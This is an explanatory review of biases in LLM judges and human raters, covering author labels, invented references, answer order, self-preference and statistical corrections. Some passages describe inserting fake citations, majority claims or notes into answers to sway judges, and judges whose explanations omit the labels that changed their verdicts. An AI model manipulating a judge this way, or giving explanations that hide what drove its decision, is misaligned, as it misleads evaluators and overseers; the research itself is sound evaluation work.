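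Other results suggest that models respond to notes about a text in general, not just to notes saying whether a person or a machine wrote it. In Marioriyad's experiment, both judges slightly favored texts labeled as AI-written over texts labeled "unknown source". On factual answers, dates had a larger effect than the human and AI labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when a note dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950 than when the dates were reversed. The researchers had assigned these dates arbitrarily, though a real date can matter when facts change.

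A stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models gave mostly similar ratings when they weren't told the source. When a note attributed a statement to a Chinese person, all four agreed with it less, and the drop was especially large for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. A model therefore doesn't necessarily favor its developer's country. The bias could still have a cultural origin, because the model's training text may contain prejudice from elsewhere.

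Experiments on training could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could test the same model before and after it learns from human ratings, much as Christian and colleagues traced reward models' values back to the original language models. If the model preferred text labeled as human-written only after this training, the training would be responsible. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes discussions of AI writing. A smaller label effect in the model trained without those discussions would support the claim that the bias came from what people had written.

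### Hiding the author

The simplest remedy is blinding, which means hiding the author's identity from the rater. For an LLM judge, a developer can remove author names, model names and similar notes from the prompt. This takes almost no effort, and Sun and colleagues recommend it.

If raters must see labels, researchers can show each pair with true labels half the time and swapped labels the other half, then average the results. In the Queneau experiment, people chose GPT-4's version in 47.8% of cases with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The average is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% without labels. For the models, the average is 47.0%, compared with 49.4% without labels. Averaging works because the labels help a text in one arrangement about as much as they hurt it in the other.

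Averaging across the two labels doesn't work as well for scores of single texts. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 with a human label and 2.53 with an AI label, which average to 2.94. Without a label, they scored 2.40. Both labels raised the score, so averaging the two labeled scores didn't remove the error.

Blinding can also fail when raters recognize the author from the text itself. Russell's experienced freelancers and, in Desai's study, Claude Fable 5.2 could usually recognize AI writing, and such raters may react to it as if it were labeled. Blinding therefore probably works best on inexperienced crowdworkers. A model may also recognize a famous text, such as Queneau's exercises, if it saw the text in training.

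Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with training in machine learning or related subjects to rate summaries of research papers. People had written some of the summaries, Llama 3.1 8B had written others, and the same model had edited the rest. Some readers were told who had written each summary, and others had to guess. Those who guessed couldn't reliably identify the author, but their ratings of a summary's clarity, completeness and credibility were linked to who they thought had written it.

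That link doesn't show that the guesses caused the ratings. A reader may guess that an AI wrote a summary because they found it unclear. Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem, so the experiments with swapped labels are better evidence of bias. Asking raters to guess the author is still useful if they guess after rating the text, because it shows whether the blinding worked.

Removing the telltale style is harder. If raters are judging factual accuracy, a developer could have one model rewrite both texts in the same plain style and then check that the facts haven't changed. This wouldn't work for ratings of style, because the rewriting would remove what the raters are supposed to judge. A rater who dislikes a phrase that AI models overuse may be making a fair judgment about the writing. The dislike is a bias only if the rater would have accepted the same phrase from a person.

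Blind ratings also can't predict how readers will respond when they know the author. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's style exercises slightly more often than Queneau's, but with true labels, slightly less often. A researcher comparing the quality of the writing should use the blind result, but a publisher that has to disclose its use of AI needs the labeled one, because its readers will see the label too.

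## Fake references, answer order and a judge's own writing

Hiding an author's name leaves other cues in place. An answer can cite a study that doesn't exist, appear before or after the answer it is compared with, or be the judge's own writing. LLM judges may respond to these cues even where human raters hardly do.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested people and LLM judges for four weaknesses: overlooking false information, responding to gendered content, deferring to signs of authority such as invented references, and favoring rich formatting. They based their questions on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require. In thousands of evaluations, both people and LLM judges, including the best models of the time, were vulnerable to varying degrees. The researchers could also exploit these weaknesses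 to attack LLM judges.

Their framework doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, because it measures how much an alteration changes the ratings, as any matched test does.

This approach suits false information less well, because adding a factual error makes an answer worse, and a careful rater should lower the rating. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* argues that overlooking a mistake, such as the claim that the square root of 36 is 7, is an error rather than a bias. The judge has misjudged the answer's quality instead of responding to something irrelevant. By that standard, only the other three weaknesses are biases.

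### How often invented references change verdicts

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* gives figures for newer judges but not for people. As in the paper's assertiveness test, the researchers had a model rewrite pairs of answers that people had compared. The model added an invented reference to the losing answer and removed any signs of authority from the winning one. In a separate test, the researchers told the judge that most people preferred the losing answer. In another, they began the winning answer with a statement such as "I am a woman". The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

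| Judge | Invented reference | Majority claim | Statement of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 62.5% | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 22.6% | 13.4% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 19.5% | 10.3% |

The stronger general-purpose models mostly ignored invented references, and some of their few changed verdicts are probably noise, as with assertiveness. A model that resists one cue may still be swayed by another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least affected by references but reversed almost a fifth of its correct verdicts after a majority claim.

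The gender figures are harder to interpret. It is odd to open an answer to a math problem with "I am a woman", so a judge may have penalized the irrelevant sentence rather than the gender. Comparing the effects of "I am a woman" and "I am a man" on the same answers would distinguish the two explanations.

### Notes attached to identical answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied similar cues by attaching short notes to answers. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine standard tests and had seven LLM judges score each answer from 1 to 10, with and without a note. One negative note claimed that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the response as high-quality, while a positive version claimed 96%. Other negative notes described the author as a known extremist or called the text raw AI output that no human had reviewed.

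To test the influence of references, the researchers inserted either a plausible citation or the words "citation needed". The table shows the effect on the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which was 5.84 when nothing was added.

| Subject of the addition | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Previous reviewers' opinions | −1.56 | −0.46 |
| Author's social identity | −0.94 | −0.19 |
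| References | −0.79 | +0.02 |
| Editing and review | −0.57 | +0.77 |
| Name of a weak or strong AI model | −0.38 | +0.01 |

An invented citation had almost no effect on the score of a single answer, but invented references changed many verdicts when weaker judges chose between two answers. Author labels also affected choices between answers more than scores. The two studies used different judges, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

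Surprisingly, a note citing praise from 96% of reviewers lowered the score. The note was inside the text that the judge had to score, so the judge may have treated it as self-promotion. The printed prompts also have a place for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's description of the method includes both. If the judge never saw the question, it had less other information on which to base its score.

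The 1.56-point drop is the largest average for any note and comes from a small model released in 2024. Across the negative versions, scores fell by an average of 0.94 points for Qwen3 14B but only 0.36 for GPT-4.1. None of the seven judges is newer than spring 2025, so current models may respond less to the notes.

Other reviewers' dislike is some evidence against an answer, so Xu and colleagues tested whether people would also mark the answers down. For each of four subjects (all in the table except AI model names), three graduate students in computer science compared 250 answers with their altered versions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the two were equally good. The average ratings for overall quality ranged from 2.96 to 2.99.

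### What the equivalence test shows

An ordinary significance test can't show that two things are equal, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule it out. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 0.30 points and ran two tests, one to rule out a true average of 2.70 or lower and the other to rule out 3.30 or higher. The versions count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which they did for all four subjects.

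With the notes about reviewers, for example, the average rating was 2.97. If the ratings of the 250 pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.5, as in a companion test on rewritten answers, the standard error would be 0.5/√250, or about 0.03 points. The average would then be more than eight standard errors above 2.70 and more than ten below 3.30.

This calculation treats the pairs as the sample, but conclusions about people depend on the number of raters. If one person in four is swayed by such notes, there is a 42% chance that a group of three includes no one who is swayed. The three students also came from one department, so they may have had similar training in ignoring irrelevant information.

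The comparison between people and models has another weakness. The students saw both versions side by side, so anyone who noticed that only the note differed had good reason to rate them equal, whereas the LLM judges scored each version alone. The description of the human test also doesn't specify whether the notes were negative, positive or mixed. If they were mixed, opposite reactions could have averaged out to about 3.

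The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the judges add a bias. Schroeder's annotators adopted most of the labels a model suggested, so people do follow verdicts they are shown in some settings. A fairer test would give each version to different people, have them score it from 1 to 10 as the judges did, and recruit dozens of raters instead of three.

### Signs of bias inside the model

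A judge's explanation doesn't reliably show whether a note influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work on undisclosed labels to six judges, all now old, and more kinds of label, including "expert" and "educated". The judges tended to favor answers with these labels but almost never mentioned them. When the notes gave dates, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 46% and 57% of their explanations for factual questions. Swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't stop them from having an effect.

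Xu and colleagues instead studied the numbers that represent a text inside the model, as Fein and colleagues had done for hedging in reward models. In three open models, they recorded these numbers at each layer for a plain answer and for the same answer with a cue added, then calculated the difference. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, three to five directions accounted for most of the change that each kind of cue caused.

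The researchers tested whether these directions affect the score. Adding the direction for a negative cue to the numbers for a plain answer lowered the score, as if the cue were present. Subtracting the direction from an answer with the cue returned the score nearly to its original level. A random direction of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching one, but clearly more than a random direction. The cues therefore seem to share part of a mechanism.

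The same directions helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. Given one answer that lost a point and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 82% of the time on three tests that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions. A language model that read only the text was correct 63% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found the directions using answers whose scores had dropped by at least two points, so some connection with low scores was built in. But if every direction just represented "bad answer", swapping one for another should have worked about as well. The experiment shows that these directions are enough to produce biased scores, though the judge may also reach such scores in other ways.

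### Testing for a preference for one position

Researchers use a swap test to check whether the order of two answers affects a judge's choice. The judge compares the same answers twice, once in each order. Its preference is stable if it picks the same answer both times, but if it picks the same position both times, the order determined its choice.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. Let F be the share of pairs in which it picks the first position both times, and S the share in which it picks the second position both times. The flip rate, F + S, is how often swapping the answers reverses the verdict. The judge's lean toward the first position is (F − S)/2. If there are no ties, this is the share of verdicts for that position minus 50%. When F and S are both 20%, the judge reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs but has no lean toward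 either position.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the size of the lean, in either direction, for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have also compared. These ten cover the full range:

| Judge | Lean toward one position |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 points |
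| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

The formula implies that a judge's flip rate is at least twice its lean. Ignoring ties, Qwen 3 8B therefore reverses its verdict on at least 38% of pairs and GPT-5.4 on at least 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's lean is small enough to allow a flip rate below 1%, but the actual rate could be higher because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the lean.

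Newer models don't always lean less. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were both released within a few months of the study, and Norman and colleagues had predicted that both would lean by less than 5 points because they reason before answering. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest leans, even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, with a reliability above 0.95.

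### Why the favored position changes

A judge can favor the first position in one task and the second in another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that on 21 of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where models judged each pair of summaries twice, GPT-4o-mini picked the second position both times for 273 pairs and the first both times for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but with summaries it picked the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first both times for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, preferred the second position much less strongly, by 68 pairs to 38.

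The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The two summaries were of about equal length, and the article came either before or after both. Judges favored the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came last, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the second position in both of its judgments of a pair 3.6 times as often as it picked the first in both. When the article came first, it picked the first position in both 52 times as often as the second.

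When the judges had to choose a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of 50%, but its reversals would favor each position equally often. Almost all of DeepSeek's reversals favored the same position, so they were mostly bias rather than noise.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supports this, since GPT-4's preference for a position almost disappeared when one model was much better than the other. The evidence in Zarei's study is weaker, because pairs with reversed verdicts were only slightly more similar than the others (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical). But similar wording doesn't mean equal quality, and nearly all the pairs were similar, so this comparison could easily miss the effect.

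A swap test can also miss a bias because of its design. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* put the better answer first in the original pair and second in the altered one, which exposes a preference for the first answer. That preference reversed 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 25% of Kimi K2's and 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A judge that always chose the second answer would have no correct verdicts to reverse, so the test would miss its bias.

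### Correcting for order

The usual remedy is to ask the judge for a verdict in each order and count a contradiction as a tie. Soumik found that this lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a test in which one answer was clearly better. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 80 of 100 pairs, right in only one order on 15 and wrong in both on 5. If it judges each pair once, in a random order, its expected accuracy is 87.5%. If contradictions count as ties, and ties count as wrong, the same judge's accuracy falls to 80%.

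To rank systems, researchers can instead count each contradiction as half a win for each side. Neither system then gains from its position, but the score understates how much better one is. If the judge contradicts itself on 40% of pairs and prefers system A in 80% of the rest, A's score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%.

Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges declare the summaries equal and having them reflect on each criterion separately before giving a verdict. They measured consistency rather than accuracy, so the judges may have declared some summaries equal when one was better.

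Asking twice also doubles the computation. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a possible shortcut. Researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal calculations of four judges as they read the answers in one order. It predicted which verdicts would reverse more accurately than methods that didn't use those calculations. A developer could then run the second order only where the classifier predicts a reversal, but would need access to the judge's internal calculations.

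### Whether people favor a position

People's ratings also depend somewhat on the order of the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers, annotators preferred the second answer more often than the first by 5.1 percentage points. Better models may have written more of the second answers, so only part of the gap may be bias. If it were all bias, the annotators' lean would be half the gap, about 2.6 points, which is less than the lean of 14 of Norman's 21 judges. The best judges lean less than the annotators would, and Qwen 3 8B leans about seven times as much.

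Larger effects appear when people choose from a list. In August 2009, Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change and found that users had been up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew as the list got longer, perhaps because users stopped reading before the end, which is harder for a rater who has to read two answers.

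In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students who compared one another's projects showed no significant tendency to favor those they had seen last. Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied the order of items across a task, rather than within a pair, and found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgments changed with that order. Shuffling the items for each annotator spreads this effect across the texts.

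Among these studies, only the one by Feng and colleagues gave people and LLM judges the same pairs in both orders, but it had different people judge each order, which inflated the human figures. To measure F and S for people, researchers would have to show each person both orders, far enough apart for the person to forget the first verdict. The available figures suggest that small judges amplify a weak human bias, while the best judges may reduce it.

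### Choosing one's own answer

A model that judges its own answers may prefer them because they are better. If it wrote the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, choosing its own answer in those 70 pairs is good judgment. The bias is the preference beyond what quality justifies, which the forum post *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* calls disproportionate self-preference.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality in 20 models. Each model answered 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others, with each pair shown in both orders. The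 researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat Flash | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | About zero |
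| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference, so these LLM judges did not generally favor themselves. When the models with the largest differences chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the winner, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

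The pairs were probably not always equally good. The two scorers' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. In a check on difficult cases, three human experts' groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. This is reasonable agreement, but one model's answers could still have been slightly better throughout.

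A more serious problem is that the baseline doesn't depend on which answers a judge prefers. For each pair of other models' answers, Yang and colleagues' formula counts both the judge choosing the first model's answer and the judge choosing the second's, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently. Subtracting it therefore doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does.

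A judge that always picks the longer answer, and writes the longest answers itself, would choose its own answer 100% of the time. With a baseline of 50%, the method would give this judge a self-preference of 50 points, even though it would have chosen the same answers if another model had written them. Similarly, LongCat may favor a style that it also writes in, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may favor a style other than its own.

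Llama 3.2 3B's baseline of 0.7% means that it chose consistently on only about 1.4% of pairs between other models, which shows how much order matters. Its difference of zero reflects this inconsistency rather than fairness.

### Comparing judges with one another

A better control is how often other judges choose the same model's texts. Suppose judge X prefers its own texts to human ones 80% of the time and other models' texts 75% of the time. If the other judges also choose X's texts 5 points more often than other models' texts, only a figure above 80% would suggest that X favors its own work.

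*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to earlier experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. The judges generally preferred model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. The order of the texts determined the choice for a median of 40% of items, which pulls every preference toward 50% and makes a small extra preference harder to detect. Some of the judges, such as GPT-3.5, are also very old.

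Zarei and colleagues found something similar with GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries. Overall, it didn't favor its own summaries any more than the other judges favored them. This is one model on one task, but the comparison avoids the problem with Yang's baseline. The evidence therefore better supports a shared preference for certain styles than a preference for one's own text, at least for these judges. Repeating Yang's experiment with other judges' choices as the baseline would show whether LongCat and Gemma are exceptions.

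### Preferring model-written text without labels

If AI judges share a preference for model-written text, it could still distort their comparisons of human and model writing. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small AI judges choose between human and model summaries of 562 news articles and how-to guides. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and the researchers asked the models for about 100 words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without author labels.

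The judges rarely chose the human summary in both orders. They chose the model's summary most often when it shared few words and phrases with the human one. When the two were very similar, position usually determined the choice, as one would expect if a judge detects little difference between them. The preference extended even to summaries by a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to require a strong writer.

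But without human raters, the experiment can't show whether the judges were wrong. The human summaries in Fang's test may have been worse. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model summaries were often preferred to the reference summaries in news datasets. The nine judges had an estimated 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the result is also weak evidence about large models.

People sometimes prefer model-written text too, including GPT-4's unlabelled style exercises and AI-written health answers and advice. The preference therefore isn't unique to models, although AI judges may still be biased.

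### A human counterpart to self-preference

In most evaluations, human raters haven't written any of the texts, so they can't favor their own. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) left people out of its test of self-preference for this reason. Human raters have this advantage because they only judge the texts, not necessarily because they judge more fairly. Developers can give AI judges the same advantage by not letting a model judge its own answers.

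A comment on a forum post, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, suggests why people might behave similarly if they judged their own work. A judge may check an answer by working out its own and seeing whether the two match. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later mark it correct, even if it neither recognizes nor prefers its own writing. A person who answers a question and grades the same answer a month later could make the same mistake twice.

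Researchers could test this by having people write answers and then, after a long delay, compare them with other people's answers with the names removed. A second group would judge the same pairs to show how often people choose each answer when it isn't their own. If the writers chose their own answers more often than the second group did, the difference would measure human self-preference, and the same calculation would work for models. The researchers would also have to ask the writers whether they recognized their work, because someone who remembers writing an answer may favor it out of pride as well as because they agree with it.

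## How to weigh human error against judge error

People and LLM judges are both biased, so choosing between them often means comparing a small, noisy set of human ratings with a very large set of judge ratings. Statisticians combine bias and noise in the mean squared error:

E[(T − θ)²] = (E[T] − θ)² + Var(T)

Here θ is the true value, T is a study's estimate of it, and E is the average over many repetitions of the study. The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, or the squared noise. The square root of the total is the typical error, in the same units as the estimate.

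### Two hundred human votes against 10,000 judge votes

Suppose two systems give equally accurate answers, so each should win 50% of comparisons on accuracy. One of them uses lists and headings, and because of this formatting it gets 56% of human votes and 65% of an LLM judge's votes. The noise in a share p from n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives these errors in percentage points:

| Raters | Votes | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
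|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 6 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| People | 10,000 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Judge | 10,000 | 15 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Judge with a smaller bias | 10,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

With this judge, the researcher should use the 200 human votes, since even 13 would be about as accurate as the judge's 10,000. But if the judge's bias were only 3 points, the judge would be more accurate than any number of human votes, because more votes would not remove the human raters' 6-point bias.

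A large sample also makes a biased result look certain. The 95% margin of error around the judge's 65% is one point, so the researcher would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist. The margin around the 200 people's 56% is seven points, so the range includes the correct answer of 50%.

Different judges have different biases, so the result also depends on which judge the researcher picks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds a term to the variance that researchers can reduce by adding judges but not by adding test items.

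### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of rating. In prediction-powered inference, the judge rates everything and people rate a random part of it. The researcher then adds the average difference between the human and judge ratings to the judge's overall average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

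θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

where s̃ is the judge's rating, s is the human rating, N is the number of items that only the judge rates, and n is the number that both rate.

In the example, the judge chooses the formatted answer in 65% of the 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, people choose it 56% of the time and the judge 65%, a difference of −9 points. Adding that difference to the judge's 65% on the 10,000 pairs gives a corrected result of 56%. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to people but keeps the people's own bias. If experts without that bias had rated the 200 pairs and split evenly, the difference would have been −15 points and the corrected result 50%.

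The corrected estimate is also only slightly more precise than the human votes alone. If people and the judge choose the same answer in 81% of the shared pairs, the noise falls from 3.5 points to 3.0. A refined version averages the corrected estimate with the plain human average. With the best weighting, the noise falls to 2.8 points, as if about 320 people had voted instead of 200. But the typical error falls only from 7.0 points to 6.6, because most of it comes from bias in the human votes.

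### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong ratings, the weighted version is the best possible unbiased correction if the labelled items are a random sample and the method doesn't model the individual questions. Its benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge ratings, n true labels can give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) true labels used alone.

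They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's ratings are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. A judge can therefore at most halve the number of true labels needed. If a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge rates 88% of its answers correctly, 500 true labels plus a million judge ratings give an estimate no more precise than 1,000 true labels alone would.

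The limit doesn't hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge rates a much weaker model. Using a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it rates could be equivalent to having up to four times as many labels. Choosing which items to label, rather than sampling them at random, might also help a little.

The theorem usually doesn't cover comparisons between well-matched systems, because each system wins about half the time while the judge is right more often than that. The formula with ρ still applies. If the judge's errors favor both systems equally, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus one. At 80% accuracy, the same labels are then as informative as 1.6 times as many without the judge. The factor is about 2 at 85% and 2.8 at 90%. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below 2 for all six models.

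A judge can be right on most questions and still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. The judge counts every answer that differs from its own as a mistake, so it gives A 95% and B 85%.

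These results also hold when the cheap rater is a person. Crowdworkers whose votes differ from the experts' need a correction, and if they are less accurate than the model they rate, the same limit applies.

### Correcting yes/no verdicts

When a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, researchers can use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It needs two figures. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge accepts a share

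p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their main example. Such a judge gives these results:

| True share of correct answers | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
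| 90% | 84% |

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. It overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, so the gap between two systems shrinks to 60% of its true size. If it accepts 60% of a system's answers, correcting for its error rates gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the true share of good answers.

Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, so errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. Having people label 200 random answers from the system instead, and counting the correct ones, would have given a margin of seven points.

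Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to correct a judge's results with counting the labels directly. On Chatbot Arena votes, the correction was not more precise than counting for any of their seven judges, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough for the correction to be more precise. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to be worth using. Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, so their correction keeps any bias in the human ratings.

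One advantage of the yes/no correction over prediction-powered inference is that it can still work when the labelled answers come from a system with a different accuracy. Suppose they come from an older system that was right 75% of the time, and the new system is right 50% of the time. The table shows that the judge's errors cancel at 75%, so prediction-powered inference would measure no bias and leave the judge's estimate of 60% for the new system unchanged. The yes/no correction would still give 50%.

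This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two systems can reverse their order. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%, but B's formatting lowers the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge accepts 66% of A's answers and 72% of B's. A correction that uses 0.7 for both estimates A's accuracy at 60% and B's at 70%, so B's false lead grows from 6 points to 10. Since formatting, confidence and length can change how easily a judge accepts an answer, researchers should estimate the error rates separately for each system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between types of output.

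Correcting for a judge's errors is also hard when the outcome is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If such a judge calls 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure is about 2%. If it had made one false match in the 94 test pairs instead of three, the corrected figure would be 4.6%. To allow for this, the study included the uncertainty of both rates in its margins of error.

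### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at the National University of Singapore, reports a much larger imbalance between the two error rates. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

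This weakness lowers overall accuracy only slightly because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Google's guidance on LLM judges therefore recommends measuring agreement with experts after correcting for chance, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). A judge that recognizes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback agrees with the experts on about 91% of items, but its chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.24.

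Such a judge can barely distinguish good systems from bad ones. Experts rated 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback as valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. The judge would approve 95.0% of Claude's feedback and 93.2% of GPT-4's, reducing a gap of nearly nine points to less than two.

The 14 judges missed many of the same errors, which limited how much voting helped. A majority vote caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter got past every judge. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected. That rule caught 31%, and its estimate for each of the six models was within 2.8 points of the experts' figure.

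Their most accurate method estimated all the error rates together. If gᵢ is the share of model i's feedback that is valid, and judge j has sensitivity vⱼ⁺ and specificity vⱼ⁻, the judge should approve a share

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢvⱼ⁺ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − vⱼ⁻)

With 14 models judging each other, there are 196 such shares and 42 unknowns. A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed shares while staying close to the experts' results for the models they checked. Without expert labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Expert labels for one model were enough to match the four-vote rule, and with labels for five, the error on the remaining model was 1.2 points.

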